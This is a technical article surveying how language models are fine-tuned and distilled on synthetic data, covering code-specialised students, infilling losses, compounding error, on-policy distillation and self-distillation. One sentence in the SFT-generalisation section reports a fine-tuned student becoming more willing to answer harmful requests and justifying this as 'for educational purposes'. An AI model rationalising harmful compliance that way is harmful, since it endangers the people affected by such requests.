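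It is also unclear whether the two models were trained the same way. Abed and colleagues describe one setup for phi-2, then a search for better settings, which they applied to every model in the later experiments. They write that they retrained phi-2 under the same conditions as CodeGemma, but the paper has no separate table for the rerun. A later experiment reports 56.7 on HumanEval for a model trained on 5,000 varied examples, where the main phi-2 table has 54.3. The higher score may come from the rerun. If so, the better settings raised phi-2's score by about two points, and the comparison in the table understates its gain.

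The labels "general" and "specialised" also fit phi-2 and CodeGemma badly. Microsoft had already included synthetic text in phi-2's pretraining, some of it about programming, and phi-2 solved almost twice as many HumanEval problems as CodeGemma before any fine-tuning. With only two models, the effect of specialisation can't be separated from the effects of different makers, designs, sizes and starting scores.

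### Easy tests and hard tests

Ahmad and colleagues trained more students of both kinds. They trained three sizes of Llama 3 and three of Qwen2.5-Coder, all base models, on their 5 million synthetic examples, and compared each result with the chat version that Meta or Alibaba had made from the same base. The table shows the difference in points.

| Size | Llama, HumanEval | Coder, HumanEval | Llama, LiveCodeBench | Coder, LiveCodeBench |
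|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B and 1.5B | +22.5 | +8.0 | +0.1 | +11.1 |
| 3B | +18.9 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +7.4 |
| 8B and 7B | +9.2 | −0.6 | +4.9 | +7.4 |

At every size, the general models score higher than the coder models on HumanEval and lower on LiveCodeBench. This matches the pattern in the example with easy and hard problems. Alibaba's two larger chat models already solved 84% and 88% of HumanEval, which left little to gain. LiveCodeBench uses contest problems, and the two smaller Llama models solved just 4.6% and 13.5% of them even after training on 5 million examples.

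Ahmad and colleagues suggest that such problems may be too complex for models with fewer than 7 billion weights. Size can't be the whole reason, because the 1.5B coder model reached 25.7% with the same training data, while the 8B Llama reached 24.1%. Pretraining on code seems to have let the coder model learn from examples that gave little help to a general model five times as large.

The baseline again complicates the comparison, because these figures measure the synthetic data against Meta's and Alibaba's own post-training, and Alibaba had tuned its coder models specifically for programming. A large gain for Llama may mean only that Meta's chat models were weak at programming for their size. The teacher was also a larger Qwen2.5-Coder model, so its programs were probably closer in style to the Qwen students' own.

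Another experiment in the same paper does not use the company baselines. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and the 7B coder model on 4 million examples made with OSS-Instruct alone, and trained fresh copies on 4 million from the full pipeline. With the full-pipeline data, Llama scored 9.2 points higher on HumanEval and the coder model 3.9 points higher. On MBPP the gains were 7.1 and 2.8. On the stricter HumanEval+ tests they were nearly equal, at 9.8 and 9.4. In this experiment, the general model was at least as sensitive to data quality as the specialised one, contrary to the rule that Kuang and colleagues propose.

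When the researchers rewrote the tasks as unfinished code to complete, both models scored lower. The coder model lost more than Llama on HumanEval (4.9 points versus 2.4) but less on MBPP (1.5 versus 3.4).

### Pairs that share their early pretraining

A cleaner experiment would use two models that differ only in their exposure to code. Two well-known pairs come close. Meta made Code Llama by training Llama 2 further on code. Rozière and colleagues report that only 4% of Llama 2's training data was code (80 billion of 2 trillion tokens). Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Coder from Qwen2.5 in the same way. The models in each pair share an architecture and their initial training, so a researcher could fine-tune both on one synthetic dataset and compare the gains. Few published experiments do this, and none of the comparisons above does.

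Even these pairs would leave some doubt. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes further pretraining on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, so the coder model has seen far more text of every kind as well as more code. A fair control would be a copy of Qwen2.5 trained further on the same amount of ordinary text, which would be very expensive. The extra pretraining also included programs written by an earlier Alibaba model, with those that wouldn't run removed, so Qwen2.5-Coder had already learned from data much like what researchers now use to fine-tune it.

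Hui and colleagues trained 7B versions on different mixtures. A version trained purely on code averaged 49.8 on common programming tests, and one trained on 70% code, 20% text and 10% mathematics averaged 48.3. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, the pure-code version scored 23.8 and the mixed version 64.5. More specialisation improved programming very little and greatly weakened other skills, some of which a model needs to understand a problem statement. Fine-tuning both versions on the same synthetic programs would test the two predictions directly, but the researchers compared the mixtures only as pretraining data.

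The closest existing test is *VerilogEval* (Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, 2023), which concerns Verilog, a language that engineers use to describe circuits. It used three versions of a 16B model called CodeGen. CodeGen's makers trained the first mainly on English text, then trained it further on six ordinary programming languages to produce the second. Other researchers made the third by training the second on Verilog code and textbooks. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned all three on 8,502 pieces of human-written Verilog from GitHub, paired with descriptions by GPT-3.5, which were the only synthetic part of the data.

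| CodeGen 16B version | Pass@1 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| English text | 33.9 |
| Then six programming languages | 37.1 |
| Then Verilog | 46.2 |

The most specialised model finished well ahead, but fine-tuning brought a larger improvement to the versions trained on six languages, which had seen little Verilog. Both predictions are therefore partly right here. The six-language models made ten passes through the data and the Verilog models made five, so the runs weren't quite identical.

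Pretraining on a large amount of code in other languages added only about three points to the final score. Liu and colleagues suggest that little of what a model learns from languages like C++ carries over to hardware. The label "code-specialised" is therefore too broad to predict much by itself, and how closely a model's pretraining matches the task matters more.

The Verilog models had already seen the fine-tuning code in pretraining, so the only new information was which description went with which program. Fine-tuning on the correct pairs raised a 2B Verilog model's score from 20.1% to 35.9%, while fine-tuning with shuffled descriptions raised it only to 21.4%. Its pass@10 rose from 55.9% to 65.7% with the correct pairs and fell to 46.1% with the shuffled ones. This looks like elicitation, since the model learned to connect requests with code it had already seen.

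These scores come from a test whose problem descriptions GPT-3.5 had also written, often by going through a program almost line by line. On problems with human descriptions, the Verilog models improved less and sometimes got slightly worse. The 16B Verilog model scored 28.8% on those, compared with 46.2% on nearly the same problems with GPT-3.5's descriptions. Part of its gain evidently came from getting better at reading GPT-3.5's style of description.

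Specialising a model before fine-tuning doesn't always raise its score. *Technical Report* (2025) adapted a model to Q, a programming language used mainly in finance, by fine-tuning it on LeetCode problems with Q solutions. The researchers started from either the plain base model or a version with further pretraining on Q. After fine-tuning, the plain base model had a success rate of 46.3%, slightly higher than the specialised version. The researchers suspect that the LeetCode solutions, which were structured like Python, fitted badly with the more general knowledge of Q from the extra pretraining. They still released the specialised version because they expected it to be more useful for other work in Q.

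### What instruction tuning costs a code model

All of these comparisons test whether a model can write code from a description or continue a program. Programmers also use code models in an editor for infilling, where the model fills a gap using the code before and after it. Developers of code-specialised models often train for infilling in pretraining. Fine-tuning on pairs of requests and responses doesn't train this ability, so a specialised student could lose it without the loss showing up on the usual benchmarks.

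In *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) call this loss the instruction-tuning tax. They compared the base and chat versions of two code-specialised families, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder, on infilling and on completing code from a description in a comment. The chat versions were better at completion at every size, but most were worse on SAFIM, a set of 17,720 infilling problems in four programming languages. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fell from 69.7% to 57.4%, and DeepSeek-Coder-33B from 64.3% to 11.0%.

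A fall to 11% suggests that the model stopped answering in a usable form, and the types of failure support this. In samples of 50 failed answers from the 6.7B DeepSeek model on SAFIM, unnecessary extra code accounted for 10% of the base version's failures and 58% of the chat version's. A chat model asked for one missing line may write a whole function, which breaks the program even if the function contains the right line. Better post-processing might recover some of these answers, so the drop in score overstates the loss of programming knowledge.

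Some of the other reported losses are doubtful. On infilling problems made from HumanEval, the scores for the two smaller DeepSeek models fall by 38 and 21 points after instruction tuning. But the paper also includes a statistical test of these models, based on the number of problems that only one version solved, and by that count both instruction-tuned versions did slightly better than their base models. The two results can't both be right. The SAFIM scores agree much better with the corresponding counts.

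Companies don't publish all the data they use to train their chat models, so these comparisons can't show whether synthetic code caused the losses. Chang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B base model on two public synthetic datasets from the Magicoder project, first one with 75,000 examples and then one with 110,000.

| Test | Base model | After 75,000 examples | After both datasets | Alibaba's chat version |
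|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval infilling | 71.0 | 71.4 | 70.1 | 61.9 |
| SAFIM infilling | 48.0 | 46.9 | 45.3 | 46.4 |
| ClassEval infilling | 79.9 | 78.2 | 77.1 | 74.9 |
| ClassEval completion | 35.9 | 59.3 | 59.3 | 58.3 |
| BigCodeBench completion | 39.7 | 38.2 | 27.9 | 46.5 |

Infilling scores fell by only about two points on average by the end of training. This drop is hard to distinguish from noise, since SAFIM scores at intermediate points in training ranged from 37.4 to 50.9. Synthetic exercises of this kind may harm infilling somewhat, but they don't explain losses as large as those of the DeepSeek chat models.

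The model's score rose by more than 23 points on one completion test, ClassEval, where it writes one method of a class from a description. It fell by 12 points on the other, BigCodeBench, where it writes programs that call functions from many libraries. Nearly all of that fall came during training on the second dataset. Alibaba's own post-training raised the same base model's BigCodeBench score by almost seven points, so instruction tuning doesn't inevitably lower it, and the loss came from this data or the way the researchers trained on it. The first dataset had helped CodeLlama-Python 7B a great deal in 2023, but a newer specialised model has much more ability to lose and probably less to learn from the same examples.

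Chang and colleagues tested no general models, so it is unclear whether those would lose less infilling ability. General models may have little to lose, in which case a comparison that omitted infilling would make the specialised models look better than it should. Broad tests can also miss a loss within programming. Abed and colleagues found that MMLU scores barely changed after training on their synthetic code, from 54.4 to 54.1, but MMLU doesn't test whether a model can fill gaps in a program.

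Stopping early would have avoided much of the loss on BigCodeBench. After only 5% of the first dataset, or about 3,750 examples, the Qwen model scored 81.7% on HumanEval, the same as after all 185,000, and it still scored 38.0% on BigCodeBench completion. The longer training helped on DS-1000, a set of data-science questions from Stack Overflow, where the score rose from 12.7% to 37.9%.

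## Training on the student's own outputs

During imitation training, a student learns to predict the 500th token of a reasoning trace from 499 tokens written by the teacher, but when it works alone, it has to predict that token from 499 of its own. Better teachers and cleaner data don't remove this mismatch. If the student makes a mistake that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from a kind of text it never saw in training, where another mistake is more likely. Researchers call the mismatch exposure bias and the resulting build-up of mistakes compounding error.

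Suppose a student has a 1% chance at each step of making a mistake it can't recover from. Its chance of getting through 50 steps is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, and its chance over 200 steps is about 13%. If it learned to recover from nine in ten of these mistakes, its chance over 200 steps would rise to about 82%. The teacher's text gives the student only limited help in learning to recover. R1's traces contain many recoveries, but they are from R1's mistakes rather than the student's. TESSY's mixed traces are closer to the student's own text, but the developer prepares them before training, and the student changes as it trains.

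### How fast errors can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that an imitator's losses can grow with the square of a task's length. Let $H$ be the number of steps, $R$ the highest possible total score, and $\varepsilon$ the student's error rate per step on the teacher's text. Up to a constant factor, the student's expected score falls short of the teacher's by at most

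$$R \, H \, \varepsilon.$$

If every step can earn one point, then $R = H$ and the bound is $H^2\varepsilon$, because the student can lose all the later points after one early mistake. With an error rate of 0.1%, the bound is a loss of 10 points out of 100 for a 100-step task and 40 out of 200 for a 200-step task. A math problem graded only on its final answer has $R = 1$, so its bound grows in proportion to the number of steps.

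This is a worst case. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that training with the ordinary log loss can keep error from growing with response length. The result requires a bounded total score and a student that can represent the teacher's behaviour. It also helps if the student uses the same weights at every step, as language models do. The loss covers the whole response, so a student that nearly minimises it must closely match the teacher over complete responses. In older theory, error also grows more slowly where the teacher could recover from a bad step.

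A small student may well fail the condition that it can represent its large teacher. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives this as an example of a case where errors can again grow with length, even if some setting of the student's weights would do much better. *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) points to one cause, the heavy penalty for giving a low probability to something the teacher writes, which can amplify errors even without exposure bias. Rohatgi and colleagues' barrier also applies to methods that add up a per-token loss on the student's own attempts. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect errors to grow with length, but doesn't guarantee that training on the student's text instead of the teacher's will fix this.

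### On-policy distillation step by step

Text sampled from the student itself is called on-policy data, and text from another model is off-policy. On-policy distillation uses the student's text and the teacher's judgement. Thinking Machines Lab, in *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), set out a simple version:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response in a single pass and returns the probability that it would have given to each of the student's tokens. It writes nothing itself.
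3. For each token, a program subtracts the log of the teacher's probability from the log of the student's. The result is the token's penalty.
4. Training makes tokens with high penalties less likely and tokens with negative penalties more likely.
5. The updated student writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, the penalty is 3.9. If the teacher instead gives it 90%, the penalty is −0.6, which is a small reward. In one example, a 4B student treated a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher mainly penalized the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty because it followed predictably from the earlier tokens.

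With $p_\theta$ for the student and $q$ for the teacher, as before, the average total penalty is the reverse KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}{q(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}\right].$$

Ordinary fine-tuning minimises the divergence in the other direction, averaged over responses the teacher writes. The two directions can rank students differently. Suppose a teacher solves a problem by method A 49.5% of the time, by an equally good method B 49.5% of the time, and gives a muddled answer 1% of the time. One small student nearly always uses A, and another uses both methods but often gives muddled answers.

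| Student | Method A | Method B | Muddled | Ordinary direction | Reverse direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to one method | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| Covers both | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.46 | 1.18 |

Lower values are better, so ordinary fine-tuning favours the student that fails 40% of the time, while the reverse direction favours the reliable one. However, as *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes, the reverse direction penalises the student only slightly for leaving good methods untried, so the student may end up with less variety than its teacher.

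Like the older kind of distillation, this method needs the teacher's probabilities, which closed models seldom provide. According to *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026), those probabilities become less reliable as the student's text moves away from anything the teacher would write. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that the method works only if the two models have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher has abilities that are new to the student. A higher test score for the teacher isn't enough, which is consistent with the problems that strong but unfamiliar teachers caused in ordinary fine-tuning.

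### What the method saves

Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts from OpenThoughts 3, which brought it to 60% on the 2024 AIME. On-policy distillation then raised it to 70% in about 150 steps, using 77,000 prompts. The lab estimated that ordinary fine-tuning would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach the same score. On that estimate, on-policy distillation takes one-ninth as much computation as fine-tuning if the teacher's traces already exist, and about one-thirtieth as much if the developer has to generate them.

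Nobody ran the 2-million-prompt version, and Thinking Machines Lab says it extrapolated from smaller runs. The comparison also changes both the teacher and the method. QwQ-32B wrote the fine-tuning traces, while the on-policy teacher was Qwen3-8B, a post-trained version of the student's base model and so probably very compatible with the student. The lab also runs a training service that supports on-policy distillation. The saving is probably real, but the figures of 9 and 30 are rough.

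Thinking Machines Lab quotes a comparison by Alibaba's Qwen team between reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. Both started from a student that scored 55.0% on the AIME after ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. Reinforcement learning gives one score per attempt, while a teacher gives one per token. The 1,800 GPU-hours exclude the compute used to train the teacher. Grading more tokens has diminishing returns, according to *Rethinking Supervision Scaling in On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

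Another of the laboratory's experiments suggests that much of the gain is elicitation. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the base model, with a single calculus problem about a limit as the only prompt. After 5,120 attempts at that problem, the student roughly matched its teacher on the AIME. One problem can't have taught it much competition mathematics, so the scores on its attempts must mostly have changed how it used what it already knew.

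### A model as its own teacher

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), which uses one model as both teacher and student and so doesn't need another model's probabilities. The teacher copy gets a question, an example answer and a request to respond in its own way, while the student copy gets only the question. The student writes a response, the teacher scores each token, and training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's. The example answer can come from a person or a closed model, because the method needs only its text.

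On a task that required choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 42% of the time without the example and 100% with it. The perfect score is unsurprising because the example shows the correct call. But the researchers read 50 responses and found the reasoning sound in all of them. The teacher copy also stayed close to the original model, with a divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the examples.

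To test whether the student's own text mattered, Shenfeld and colleagues also trained students on fixed responses from the same teacher copy. These students did better than ones fine-tuned on the original examples but worse than the SDFT student. Since the teacher was the same, the remaining difference must come from training on the student's current text. The direction of the divergence seems to matter less. Shenfeld and colleagues derived their method from the reverse KL but found that the ordinary direction, computed on the student's text, worked best.

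SDFT also helped with new facts. The researchers wrote questions about natural disasters in 2025, which the model couldn't have read about in pretraining. The model got 80% of the test questions fully right after ordinary fine-tuning on question-answer pairs, and 89% after SDFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 80% and 98%.

SDFT improved a reasoning model's accuracy even when the training answers had no reasoning traces, while standard fine-tuning on them reduced it. Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 31.2% on medical questions before training, 23.5% after standard fine-tuning, and 43.7% after SDFT. Its responses became 29% shorter after standard fine-tuning and 9% shorter after SDFT.

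These results seem to conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, whose student got much worse at mathematics after training on traces written with the answer in view. In SDFT, the student writes without seeing the answer, so it doesn't train on such traces. SDFT students still picked up some of the habit, sometimes opening with "Based on the text..." when there was no text, until the researchers left the first few tokens out of the loss. The SDFT researchers also didn't test competition mathematics, where Lee and colleagues found the greatest harm.

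SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and about four times as long. It relies on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt, so its benefit depends on the model's size. On science questions, a 3B model did worse with SDFT than with ordinary fine-tuning, while a 7B model did four points better and a 14B model seven points better. The researchers also had difficulty using SDFT to turn a model that doesn't reason at length into one that does.

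### How the models of 2026 use distillation

Several developers now use on-policy distillation to combine specialist models into one. Training a single model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, then code, then tool use tends to weaken the earlier skills. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), DeepSeek-V4's developers instead trained a separate expert for each field and used them all to teach a single student, with the reverse KL computed on the student's own text. MiMo-V2-Flash uses the same method, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has more than ten specialist teachers. GLM-5's developers distill from earlier versions of the model after reinforcement learning, to restore skills that had weakened.

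The teachers in these cases are usually the same size as the student and come from the same base model, so their style is already close to the student's. The developers own the teachers and can therefore access their output probabilities. The new ability comes from the specialists' reinforcement learning, and distillation combines what they learned in one model. Qwen3's developers used the method in the older way, with a large teacher and small students. Composer 2.5, a model from the programming-tool company Cursor, learns from a copy of itself that is given a hint, much as in SDFT.

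This is good evidence that developers find the method worth using, but weaker evidence of how much it improves a model, because the finished models also differ in their data, pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### Does fine-tuning memorise and reinforcement learning generalise?

A dispute over how fine-tuning affects a model's other abilities stems from the same concern about whose text the student trains on. The title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, became the dispute's slogan. They trained an 11B Llama model to make 24 from four playing cards and to follow directions through a city, then changed the rules. Jacks, queens and kings, which had all counted as 10 in training, now counted as 11, 12 and 13, and they replaced directions such as "north" with "left" and "right".

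Before the main training, the model chose the right step 80.8% of the time under the new directions. Reinforcement learning on the old directions raised this to 91.8%, whereas further fine-tuning lowered it from 80.8% to 1.3%. In the card game, the score started at 11.5% and rose to 15.0% with reinforcement learning or fell to 3.4% with fine-tuning.

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested imitation more directly by training two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They trained one copy on Qwen3-32B's correct reasoning traces and the other by reinforcement learning from the known answers.

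| Test | Before training | Teacher's traces | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Training on the traces improved planning as much as reinforcement learning did, and science nearly as much, but it made the student worse at programming and following instructions. Huan and colleagues also found that it moved the model's token probabilities further from the original model's than reinforcement learning did. They report that the reinforcement-trained model averaged 60.0 on reasoning outside mathematics, but its four scores average 51.0, which is closer to the 45.3 of the student trained on traces.

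### Replies that blame the training settings

Chu's fine-tuned models may have understood the task but ignored the changed instructions. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* with Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. After fine-tuning on moves called up, down, left and right, a Qwen model solved 98% of the puzzles, but it solved none when the prompt renamed the moves. When the researchers kept the new names in the prompt but graded its answers by the old ones, it solved 93%, because it had learned to ignore the move names in the prompt, which never changed in training.

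Using different names for the moves in each training example largely fixed this, raising success with unseen names to between 84% and 92%. Adding reasoning traces raised it to at least 97%, compared with 55% to 76% for reinforcement learning. On the hardest puzzles, which were larger and had more boxes than those in training, training with traces scored 40% and reinforcement learning scored 10%. Reinforcement learning did better in one comparison, a five-card version of the card game with a Llama model. The study covers only two tasks and two models, and some of its reinforcement learning results were weak. The Llama model trained that way solved only 43% of even the ordinary Sokoban puzzles. The traces also came from a model already trained by reinforcement learning on each task, so the student benefited indirectly from that training.

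Huan's result may depend on stopping training too early. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* used the same student and teacher with about 20,000 mathematics traces. After one pass through the data, the student was worse at following instructions, as in Huan's experiment. After eight passes, its scores had risen above their starting points on IFEval (from 64.2 to 68.9), LiveCodeBench (from 37.5 to 55.1) and GPQA (from 44.1 to 63.3). With the number of training steps held equal, repetition helped more than variety. The student scored 61.7 on the AIME after eight passes over 2,500 examples, compared with 48.0 after one pass over 20,000.

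Even traces from a toy arithmetic game raised the LiveCodeBench score to 43.8, whereas a public set of lower-quality mathematics solutions lowered it to 20.4. The student also became more willing to answer harmful requests and sometimes reasoned that they were "for educational purposes". The study removes much of the support for the view that imitation can't transfer, but it doesn't include a reinforcement-learning run for comparison.

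Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and found that earlier comparisons had given fine-tuning much less data. Their reinforcement learning used eight attempts per problem, while the usual fine-tuning set has one correct answer per problem. With one answer per problem, fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning in mathematics but did worse on 12 tests of other reasoning. With about 138,000 attempts, as many as reinforcement learning used, fine-tuning caught up. About 98,000 of those attempts ended in wrong answers, and including them helped.

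The best mixture outperformed reinforcement learning. It took 90% of its text from a version of the student already trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from the stronger Qwen3-14B. This supports training mostly on text familiar to the student, with a little outside variety, but the mixture still required reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote most of the data.

Some of the reported forgetting is also a failure to format answers correctly. In Hou's experiments with one answer per problem, the student trained on Qwen3-14B's text scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would get about 10%. Losing knowledge can't push a score that far below chance, so the student had probably stopped giving answers in a form that the marking software could read. That is still a fault, but it is much easier to repair than lost knowledge.

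### Why fresh text from the student reduces forgetting

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) credits the milder forgetting in reinforcement learning to on-policy data. Changing the reinforcement-learning algorithm affected how much the model gained, but hardly affected how much it forgot. Fine-tuning on text the model wrote before training began still caused severe forgetting. Having the model write new text at the start of each pass reduced the forgetting.

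Thinking Machines Lab saw the same problem when it fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the model's own answers to chat prompts. Every practical learning rate lowered the model's IFEval score. According to the lab, this happens because a finite batch never exactly matches the model's probabilities, so each update changes the model slightly, and the stored answers soon come from an earlier version of the model. The damage isn't always large, though. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own best programs, its programming scores hardly changed.

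On-policy distillation can also restore abilities that a model lost during fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on its company documents, then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher on ordinary chat prompts.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
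| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The last step recovered most of the lost instruction following without losing any of the new knowledge. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical paper, also finds little difference between self-distillation and ordinary fine-tuning for learning a single task, so self-distillation may be more useful for retention.

### When imitation should still come first

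On-policy methods can score only what the student writes, so they can't reinforce readable answers or rechecking if the student never produces them. All of Chu's reinforcement-learning runs on the card game failed when they skipped fine-tuning, because the Llama model wrote long, rambling replies. Lin's models also needed a short round of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning can raise the probability of text that the student would almost never write, while training with the reverse KL mostly shifts probability among outputs the student already produces.

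Imitation is therefore a sensible first stage for a base model that has to learn to reason at length, and often the only practical one when the teacher is closed. It also takes little effort when someone has already published good traces. There is less reason to start with imitation when the student is already a well-trained reasoning model, because a teacher's text has done the most harm to such models.

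The first stage can be too short or too long. The student in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* looked worse outside mathematics until it had made several passes through the data. But Chu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning couldn't restore a model's ability to follow new rules once fine-tuning had gone too far. In Thinking Machines Lab's run, the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts brought quick gains, and gains came more slowly after that. A developer can look for that slowdown and test several saved versions on tasks outside the training data before switching to the student's own text.
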